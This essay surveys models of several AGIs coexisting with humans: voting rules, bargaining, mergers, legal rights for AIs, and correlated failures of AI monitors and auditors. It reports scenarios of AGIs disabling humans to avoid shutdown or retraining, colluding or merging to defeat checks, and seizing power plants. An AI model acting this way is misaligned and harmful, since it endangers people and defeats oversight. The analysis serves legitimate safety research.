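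Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend ensuring that an AGI loses a lot if its attack fails, giving defenders a head start through automatic repair of software flaws, and keeping AGIs unsure of their rank. That uncertainty would undermine an alliance, whose members need to know who the leader is. It looks useful in the model partly because the AGIs there cannot make deals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave deals out because a leader could accept concessions and attack anyway, but they allow that valuable trade might give it a reason to keep its word. They are also unsure whether more AGI projects would make humanity safer overall. More projects mean shorter lags, but they also make it harder for humans to refrain from building such systems, or to find and disable the dangerous ones.

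### An AGI that declines to build its successor

A leading system might also limit itself. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from Bostrom's example of an AGI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In Gans's model, the strong take whatever they want from the weak without any loss to themselves, and coalitions cannot form. The paperclip AGI begins with no power. It can improve only by building other AIs with specialised goals, so to become powerful it has to build an AI whose goal is to accumulate power.

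If the paperclip AGI switched on an AI that could seize resources, that AI would be stronger than its maker and would want something different, so it would take the maker's resources along with everyone else's. The AGI foresees this and never switches it on. It still builds research AIs, which cannot seize anything, and trades for its materials. Humans end up no worse off, because the AGI has the same trouble as humans in controlling a more powerful machine.

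The result depends on the improved system being a separate system with its own goals. If an AGI can become more powerful while remaining committed to its original goal, no successor threatens it, and it may take everything. Gans says he cannot settle which case is right. The result also requires that the AGI be no better than humans at controlling what it builds. Gans thinks this is plausible, because a machine built to gather power would never be certain it had gathered enough.

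Even slight control over a successor might be enough to persuade an AGI to build one. Suppose the AGI gets 10 units of resources if it holds back, 1,000 if it builds a successor that stays loyal, and none if the successor turns on it. If it values every unit equally, it will build the successor whenever the chance of loyalty exceeds 1%. In Gans's model, the AGI holds back because that chance is effectively zero.

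Competition makes restraint even harder. If a rival is about to build a powerful successor, the cautious AGI may lose its resources whether or not it builds one too. Its caution also makes no difference if a human developer decides to build the next system.

### How close the leading developers are

No developer is far ahead at present. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test scores into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By that conversion, Astra could handle tasks about a third longer, but it was three points behind Fable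 5.1 on software engineering.

By mid-November their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, topped the index. Epoch had changed its method earlier that month, so the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

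The lead also changes hands often. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, but the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

Which company is ahead depends on the ranking. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that in November Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On Arena, where users choose between anonymous answers, Gemini 4 Carbon led the week to 22 November with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's best model had 1,506, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). By the usual formula for such scores, users would prefer Google's answer to Anthropic's about 53% of the time. The highest-placed Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd and would win about 44%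 of votes against the leader. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025 and that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, compared with its October 2025 estimate of three months and 7 points. For cyber capabilities, which matter most for sabotage, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. The general gap may be larger, since *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

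Test scores also leave out much of what would make a developer powerful. If two companies have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that company is more powerful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has just 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. It also puts the growth in spending on computing at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If those rates continued for three years, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would grow by a factor of 2.4, whereas the doubling model assumes that everyone grows at the same rate. Some of the strongest systems are also not on general sale. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, only to security customers it has approved.

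If the lead is roughly seven weeks and strength doubles every four months, the leader is about 1.3 times as strong as each rival and could not beat two of them together. If strength instead doubled every week, the leader would be 128 times as strong as each rival. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader doesn't need such fast growth, because a seven-week lead is enough for any attack that takes less than seven weeks to prepare.

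## How several AGIs and humans would reach a joint decision

Suppose the region with 100 gigawatts has three AGIs, A, B and C, and a human electorate. No AGI can defeat the others, so any large project needs some agreement. Each AGI has 30 votes, the humans together have 10, and everyone respects the result. A and B propose to build the 40-gigawatt computing project together.

In the earlier example, the project was worth 10 points to the AGI that wanted it, while the blackouts did 15 points of harm to people. If A and B share the benefit, each gains 5, and C neither gains nor loses. A and B can negotiate this deal, as a group of AGIs is supposed to, and under simple majority rule they win with 60 votes out of 100. The project then goes ahead although it does more harm to people than good to A and B.

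### Majority, supermajority and unanimity

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compare voting rules by adding up two costs. External costs are the losses a person suffers from decisions that others make. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because anyone who would lose can refuse. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as the rule gets stricter, and rise steeply near unanimity, because each party can withhold its agreement to get a larger share. The best rule has the lowest total. They see no special reason to choose a simple majority, and favour stricter rules for decisions that can do more damage.

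Unanimity would stop the computing project because A and B would have to offer people at least 15 points to accept the blackouts, and the project yields only 10. If it yielded 20, they could give people 16 and still gain 4 between them, assuming that points work like money and are worth the same to everyone. So unanimity need not block useful projects, as long as the winners can compensate the losers and nobody prevents a deal by asking for too much.

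A strict rule does more harm when the current situation is already bad. Suppose the region approved the project when it had spare capacity, but demand has since grown and homes now go short. Repeal needs the consent of A and B, who would lose from it. A veto makes harmful policies rarer, but it can also make them harder to reverse, so they last longer. One remedy is to let each permission expire after, say, two years. A and B would then need everyone's consent to continue, and a deadlock would end the project instead of preserving it.

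Small changes to a voting rule between a bare majority and unanimity can have odd effects. The lawyer John Banzhaf argued in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965) that a party's number of votes is a poor guide to its power. His measure counts the winning combinations in which a party is decisive, meaning that they would lose without it. At a quota of 51 votes, eight combinations of A, B, C and the humans (H) can win: AB, AC, BC, ABC, ABH, ACH, BCH and ABCH. Every combination that wins with H would also win without it, so the humans have no power by this measure, even though they hold 10% of the votes.

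At a quota of 61, two AGIs fall one vote short. The winning combinations are now ABC, ABH, ACH, BCH and ABCH. Each party is decisive in the three three-party combinations that include it, and no party is decisive when all four agree. By this measure, the humans have as much power as an AGI with three times their votes.

Raising the quota further, to 71, would make the humans powerless again. Two AGIs and the humans have only 70 votes together, so a proposal would pass only if all three AGIs supported it, and the humans' votes could not change the result.

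| Votes needed | Combinations that win | Humans' share of Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|
| 51–60 | Any two AGIs, with or without the others | 0% |
| 61–70 | Any three parties, or all four | 25% |
| 71–90 | All three AGIs, with or without the humans | 0% |
| 91–100 | All four parties | 25% |

With a quota of 91 or more, the humans can block anything. With a quota of 61 they can't, because the three AGIs have 90 votes. A and B could give C a third of the benefit, which leaves each AGI with about 3.3 points, and pass the computing project without asking anyone else. Banzhaf's measure doesn't reflect this because it treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, whereas AGIs with similar interests would often vote together.

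### Separate chambers and veto players

A constitution could instead give humans their own chamber. A proposal would then need the support of two of the three AGIs (A, B and C) in one chamber and a majority of people in the other (H). The winning combinations are ABH, ACH, BCH and ABCH. The humans are decisive in all four and each AGI in two, so the humans have 40% of the Banzhaf power and each AGI has 20%. The humans can veto any proposal but no single AGI can, so an AGI that profits from a harmful project cannot block its repeal alone. An AGI that copies itself might take over the AGI chamber, but it would gain no votes in the human one.

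Majority rule in the human chamber still allows a majority to approve a project that harms the minority. If the blackouts affected only 40% of households, the other 60% might approve the project in return for a small discount on their bills.

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a policy can change. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that adding veto players makes policy harder to change, but only if the new ones want something sufficiently different from the rest.

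Suppose A wants a computing project of 40 gigawatts, B wants one of 30, and people want one of 5 that would run medical research on its spare capacity. Each side prefers the size closest to its ideal. If A and B could decide alone, they would agree on something between 30 and 40. There is no project yet, so people would accept at most 10, which is as far above their ideal as zero is below it. If people have a veto, the project can't be larger than 10 gigawatts. Taking away B's veto would change nothing, because B accepts every size that both A and the people accept. Adding ten more AGIs with ideals between 5 and 40 wouldn't change the result either.

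If the project already uses 20 gigawatts, its size can't change. People want it smaller and the AGIs want it larger, so each side blocks the other's proposals.

The right to make proposals matters too. Any project size up to 10 gigawatts is better for everyone than no project. If A can make a single offer that the others must accept or reject, it will propose just under 10, whereas people making that offer would propose 5. AGIs could draft thousands of proposals in the time a parliament takes to read one, so a veto protects people less if the constitution leaves all the drafting to AGIs.

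### What each side gets without a deal

How much a veto helps people depends on what happens after they use it. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash accounts for this in a theory of negotiation that starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail.

Suppose an AGI and humans have to divide 100 units of resources. Let d_A and d_H be what the AGI and the humans would get without a deal, and let x and y be their shares with one. Nash showed that a few conditions of fairness and consistency lead to the division that maximises

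(x − d_A) · (y − d_H), where x + y = 100.

If every unit is worth the same to whoever receives it, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the deal adds.

| Situation | Without a deal (AGI, humans) | What a deal adds | Settlement (AGI, humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AGI partly depends on humans | 40, 10 | 50 | 65, 35 |
| Humans can cut the AGI's payoff to 10 | 10, 10 | 80 | 50, 50 |
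| The AGI is self-sufficient | 90, 0 | 10 | 95, 5 |

If the humans can cut the AGI's payoff from 40 to 10, they gain 15 units without having to carry out the threat. If the AGI can manage almost entirely without them, the humans get 5 units, even with a constitutional veto over everything.

The AGI's share also equals 50 + (d_A − d_H)/2, so it depends only on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. Cutting off an AGI may also hurt people, for instance if it runs their hospitals. If the cutoff would reduce the AGI's payoff from 40 to 10 and the humans' from 10 to 0, the AGI gets 55 and the humans get 45, which is still more than the 35 they would get without the threat. A threat that would lower both payoffs by 10 leaves the split unchanged. The AGI can also make threats, and if it can reduce the humans' payoff from 10 to 0 without lowering its own, it gets 70.

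The equal split assumes that both sides are equally patient, but people in the middle of a blackout would be in a hurry. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), the economist Ariel Rubinstein has the parties take turns making offers while delay makes a deal worth less to them. Suppose each round of delay reduces what the deal would add by 5% for people but only 1% for the AGI. If the AGI makes the first offer, it gets about 84% of what the deal adds. Starting from 40 for the AGI and 10 for people, they would settle at 82 and 18.

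Having several AGIs can help people if the AGIs compete. Suppose people own a site that would be worth 100 units if an AGI used it, and is worth nothing otherwise. With a single AGI, people and the AGI would split the gain equally. With two AGIs, A and B, A might offer people 50 units, but B could offer 60 and still gain 40. The bidding would continue until people got nearly all 100 units. If A and B agreed to bid as one, people would get only 50 again. If A and B could produce the 100 units together without the site, they would have no reason to bid for it.

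### When several AGIs become one

An agreement to bid together is fragile because either AGI could break it for a better deal. A and B could make it permanent by building a common successor or by rewriting themselves to pursue a single combined goal. They might want to do so even if they had no plans to take advantage of anyone else. For example, if each spends a fifth of its resources guarding against the other, both could gain by merging.

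A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), gives the combined goal its form. Suppose each member of a group chooses consistently among risky options, the group as a whole does so too, and the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. The group must then act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

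U = w_A · u_A + w_B · u_B

This has the same form as Hibbard's formula for whom an AI system serves. The theorem does not determine the weights, so A and B would have to bargain over them, and the one with the better disagreement point would get a larger weight. Anyone outside the merger has a weight of zero. With equal weights, the merged AGI values the computing project at ½ · 5 + ½ · 5 = 5 points and ignores the 15 points that people lose, unless A or B already cared about people.

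Fixed weights become a problem when the members disagree about the facts. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch considered two parties with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both. They want a plan that neither could improve for itself without hurting the other. Critch showed that the machine must then give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. It multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what then happened, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

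Suppose A and B begin with equal weights, and A gives a dry summer an 80% chance while B gives it 20%. If the summer is dry, their weights become 80% and 20%. If they make the same forecasts a year later and the summer is dry again, A's weight rises to 94%.

People who joined such a merger could lose their influence quickly. Suppose they negotiate half of the weight, but an AGI forecasts better and on average assigns 20% more probability than they do to what actually happens. After 20 observations, its weight is about 38 times theirs, which leaves them with less than 3% of the total. Both sides might sign this deal willingly, because each expects its own forecasts to be more accurate. People could protect themselves by adopting the AGI's forecasts, if they trusted it enough, or by insisting on fixed weights, which both sides would initially see as a worse deal.

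Merging is also harder in practice than in the formulas. An AGI's goals may not fit neatly into a utility function, and each AGI would need proof that the other had revealed the code it actually runs. AGIs of roughly human ability might not be able to merge for some time. If they do merge, and nobody outside the merger can challenge them, the result is a singleton by Bostrom's definition. It might still run on a thousand machines that try out competing plans, but A, B and C would always vote the same way, so a quota of 61 would no longer protect anyone.

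### Constitutions for AGIs

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, want to keep the AGIs' goals different. They argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, far more capable than any individual, made up of people, companies and machines that make requests of one another. It has no single goal and advances largely through voluntary exchanges, which tend to leave the participants better off. They say that designers who can control the first AGI well enough to give it a good goal could also prevent it from taking over, and should then release many AGIs that serve different people.

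The main model for Peterson and colleagues is the United States constitution, whose designers, they say, cared more about avoiding tyranny than about creating an ideal government. It sets institutions with different interests against each other. This slows decisions, but Peterson and colleagues consider gridlock acceptable if it lowers the risk of disaster. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, they accept high decision costs because the external costs of a bad AGI could be unlimited.

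The analogy holds only if AGIs find it as hard to conspire as politicians do. They may find it much easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. If so, the checks among them would do little to protect people. Peterson and colleagues concede that designers of institutions for AGIs have less knowledge to draw on than the American founders, who had centuries of knowledge about human nature and politics. Voluntary exchange also protects only those who take part in it. A and B both agreed to the computing project, but the people who lose their electricity were not part of the deal. In the longer run, the waste heat from an enormous population of AIs trading peacefully among themselves could make the planet too hot for people.

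Peterson and colleagues expect people's skills to lose most of their economic value once AGIs are common, while returns on capital become extraordinary. They therefore want everyone to own capital. Each person alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources in space on an "Inheritance Day", an idea they take from the engineer Eric Drexler. Trusts would hold most of this wealth at first and release it gradually, since few people have experience managing wealth of that kind.

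This would give people something to bargain with, but legal title to an asteroid improves what they would get without an agreement only if someone can enforce it against the AGIs, which would presumably own the rockets needed to reach it. The plan relies on secure software for enforcement. A mathematical proof that a program is secure holds however intelligent the attacker is, provided that the hardware works as its designers intended. The more immediate obstacle is that few companies would pay for such software. According to the proposal, widespread adoption becomes very unlikely if security adds even 3% to the cost.

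A constitution also needs somebody to notice when a party breaks it. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, propose giving this job to other AI systems. Governments would run systems with explicit values, such as transparency and due process, to check the systems of companies and of other branches of government. Companies' systems would also check the government's. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might judge whether the executive's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Without such systems, they warn, financial regulators will be using spreadsheets to police traders who have AI.

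An AI auditor could catch A exaggerating how much spare electricity the region has, but somebody has to be able to act on the finding. If the auditor reports that hospitals will go short of electricity, and A and B still have enough votes, the project goes ahead. The auditor also should not be a copy of the system it audits.

Evans and colleagues expect a plural future partly because their own research found that some reasoning models solve hard problems better by simulating a debate among several viewpoints. This finding is a good reason to value disagreement, but weak evidence that separate AGIs would restrain each other. The viewpoints in such a debate all belong to one model working on one answer, so none of them has anything to gain by cheating the others.

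*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) instead proposes dividing each task among three bodies. One sets the goal and the limits, another does the work, and a third verifies the result before anything irreversible happens. The AGI that wanted 40 gigawatts would then neither write the rules for sharing electricity nor judge whether it had followed them. This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from a foundation that promotes its own blockchain for running the scheme.

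### Trade instead of conflict

All these arrangements require AGIs that would rather keep to them than overthrow them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law now gives them the opposite incentive. (Goldstein also co-wrote *The Polarity Problem*.) An AGI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has every reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the state will help. The AGI therefore has a reason to disable humans first, and humans know it. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with made-up payoffs:

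| | AGI attacks | AGI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AGI 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AGI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

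A treaty between humans and AGIs would not prevent an attack, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful one. Courts can, however, enforce small contracts, such as an agreement to exchange computing time for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. In their model, each trade gives both sides 3 units, and a war would end all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 units it could have gained by a surprise attack.

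The model ignores the possibility that later gains count for less, for instance because trade might break down. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just mean more trades are needed, but if the gains shrink too quickly, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction r less than the one before, trading forever is worth 3/r in total, which is more than 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. This condition is easier to meet when trade is frequent. At a thousand trades a day, it holds even if the value of a trade falls by 45% every day.

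Fear can start a war even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, as it could between the two AGIs with arsenals. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, trading is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would also help, by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

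War also destroys things that both sides want. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting. By Nash's rule, they would evenly split the 20% saved by avoiding war and settle at 50% each. If the AGI had an 80% chance of winning, it could expect 64% from war and the humans 16%, so they would settle at 74% and 26%. Both would still prefer the deal to a war, but the humans' share shrinks as the AGI gets stronger.

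Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each side had work or goods that the other could not easily replace.

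Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to offer an AGI that does everything better than they do, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but this would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AGI with better uses for its chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers. But unlike the lawyer, an AGI can copy itself, and it could design a cheap machine for each job it would otherwise give to people. Several AGIs could also hire each other, which Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out because it treats all AIs as one player.

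Property could also make an AGI more dangerous, since it could buy chips, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight and disclosing how it uses its computing power. An AGI with property would have something to lose if it broke the rules. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AGIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves. Denying them the right to copy themselves would at least limit the problem of AGIs multiplying to win elections. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, but point out that foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts without a vote.

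None of this would restrain an AGI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and say their argument also fails for a weaker AGI that is short of energy. People can live without advanced chips, so an AGI that is short of chips can employ them without giving up what it needs most. But people can't live without energy, so every worker kept alive would use some of what an energy-short AGI lacks, and its best option may be to seize the power plants and let people die. The 40-gigawatt computing project is an example of an energy shortage.

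## When adding systems lowers the risk and when it raises it

A vote protects people only against acts that the losing side can't carry out alone. If A loses the vote on the 40-gigawatt computing project and can't build it without help, the project won't be built. But if A wants to release a dangerous virus and already has a laboratory, A can still release it after losing a vote. Adding more AGIs to the region makes the project harder to approve, but it also adds systems that might release a virus.

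### The same five AGIs under three rules

Suppose there are n AGIs, and each would back a given harmful policy with probability p. Suppose also that they are independent, so that learning what one would do gives no information about the others. If all of them must consent, the probability that the policy goes ahead is

pⁿ

If any k of them are enough, it is

Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

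where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j systems out of n. If any one of them can act alone, it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, the results are:

| Number of AGIs | All must consent | A majority is enough | Any one can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.0003 | 0.69 |

Going from one AGI to five makes the policy 10,000 times less likely if all must consent, and about four times more likely if any one can act alone. Each of the five would need a risk of about 0.02, about a fifth of the single AGI's, to bring the risk in the second case back down to 0.1.

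Majority rule helps only if the systems are reasonably good. If each AGI has a 60% chance of backing the policy, a majority of five will back it 68% of the time. Adding weak systems to a strong one can also raise the risk. If one AGI has a 2% chance of backing the policy and two others each have a 30% chance, a majority of the three will back it about 10% of the time, so people would be safer with the good AGI alone. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar effect in current models. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15, a majority vote on a hard test scored on average 10 percentage points below the trio's best member. Requiring unanimous consent avoids this problem, because a bad system can't pass a policy that a good one refuses.

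### Which harms need many hands

The amount of damage an act does is a poor guide to how many parties it needs. A vast construction project needs land, materials, workers and power, usually from different owners. One party may be enough to release a pathogen or publish the recipe for it. Any of twenty advanced nations might one day be able to cool the whole planet on its own by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere.

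Some harmful acts are hard to prepare but easy to carry out. If making a pathogen requires equipment from ten suppliers but releasing it only requires opening a window, a consent rule has to apply to getting the equipment. Technology can also let a single party do what once required many. Bostrom's imagined atomic bomb made of glass, metal and a battery is an extreme example. An AGI with its own robots, mines and generators might be able to build even the computing project alone.

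### The unilateralist's curse

Five AGIs with good intentions can still produce the bad result in the last column. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but don't know exactly what that is. Each member estimates the value of an act as its true value V plus a random error, equally likely to be positive or negative, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The act therefore happens whenever the highest estimate is above zero, so the member that most overestimates the act's value decides for everyone.

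Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single party would wrongly think the act beneficial 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party thinks so is about 50% with four parties, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. It rises because the highest estimate gets further above the truth as the group grows, even though the average gets closer to it.

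Bostrom and colleagues give historical examples. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

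Parties that recognise this situation can protect themselves by voting and keeping to the result. In the example with five parties, a majority vote lowers the chance of the harmful act from 58% to 3%. Letting one arbitrarily chosen party decide for all five would lower it to 16%, the same as if there were only one party. If the parties can't communicate, each can require a higher estimate of the act's value before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0 for one party, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

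These remedies depend on everyone cooperating. Bostrom and colleagues describe a nation that wants a vote on a geoengineering project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. An AGI with different goals could do the same. It also matters who votes, because if only parties able to carry out the act can vote, three AGIs could approve something millions of people oppose.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that acting without permission has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier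 generations may have been too obedient for other reasons. History is also a poor guide to the worst cases, since nobody would be left to record a mistake that killed everyone. A society can survive many foolish leaks in exchange for one as valuable as Ellsberg's, but it may not survive many engineered pandemics.

The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a good policy. If each of five AGIs has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one does is again 41%. Requiring everyone's consent therefore works best when doing nothing is safe. Swedish State Railways once used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the lights turned red, which was usually safe because it stopped the trains. Requiring every AGI to approve a plan to contain a pandemic is more dangerous, because any one of them could block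 it.

### Flaws that all the systems share

The figure of 0.00001 for five AGIs holds only if they fail independently. Engineers who build in backup parts have long worried about common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a flaw, a supplier or, for AI, a training method. In one aircraft crash, a single vibration disabled all three parts of a system designed to survive the loss of one.

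Suppose a shared flaw makes every AGI back the harmful policy with probability s. When the flaw has no effect, each AGI backs the policy independently with probability a. The probability that all n consent is then

s + (1 − s) · aⁿ

Chen uses the same formula for language models that fail together. If each AGI's total risk is still 0.1, and a fifth of that comes from the shared flaw, then s is 0.02 and a is about 0.08. With five AGIs, the second term is less than 0.000004, so the total risk is 0.02. That is a fivefold reduction, compared with ten-thousandfold if the systems failed independently.

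Most of that improvement comes from the second AGI, which lowers the risk from 0.1 to 0.027. The third lowers it to just over 0.02, and a hundred more would hardly change it, because they would all have the same flaw.

| Rule for five AGIs | Independent | A fifth of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must consent | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Three are enough | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
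| Any one can act alone | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.1 |

The more alike the AGIs are, the more they tend to go wrong on the same occasions, and the closer each result comes to the 0.1 of a single system. Similarity makes people less safe if all the AGIs must consent, and somewhat safer if any one can act alone.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases.

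Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which can give wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so having different teachers had not prevented them.

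A second program would still have helped a great deal. The published counts imply that one program picked at random failed on about 700 cases in a million, and that two picked at random failed together on about 13. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on fewer than one. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper, cites later work by Hatton showing that several versions can improve reliability even when their failures are related.

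The experiment used a single small problem, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to others. Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* rebuts their criticisms. But those who assume independence have to prove it, which is hard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption when the claimed failure rate is extremely low. Even showing with 95% confidence that five AGIs wrongly agree less than once in 100,000 times would take about 300,000 trials without a single such failure, and a society can't try out that many potentially ruinous policies.

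### Language models make similar mistakes

Current AI models are less varied than one might expect from their number. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among accurate models from different companies.

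Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that used language models to rank job applicants. Each firm interviewed its top quarter. If the firms' choices were independent, all 20 would reject 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, all 20 rejected about 20%. Some of that agreement may be justified, since the firms were filling the same job and some applicants were unsuitable. But the pⁿ formula can be far from the actual result when the systems share their training and the task.

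The trend among more capable models is worrying. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how far two models agree beyond chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, the score is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

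The similarity also affects AIs that check other AIs. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and all nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. An AGI auditor could therefore approve a bad plan without colluding, because it would have made the same mistake.

Forecasts matter more for policy than exam questions do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model), a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

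If every pair has correlation r, an average of n estimates is only as accurate as an average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent ones. At 0.77, three models count as 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models on estimation questions, so 30 of them count as 1.65. By this formula, no number of such models could count as more than 1.7.

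In the example where a shared flaw causes a fifth of each AGI's risk, the correlation between any two AGIs' votes is 0.18, which is within the human range. If the correlation is 0.59, the risk that all five consent is about 0.06 in the same model. At 0.77, it is about 0.08, barely lower than the risk from a single AGI. These figures are only illustrative, because an error in an estimate is different from a vote for a harmful policy.

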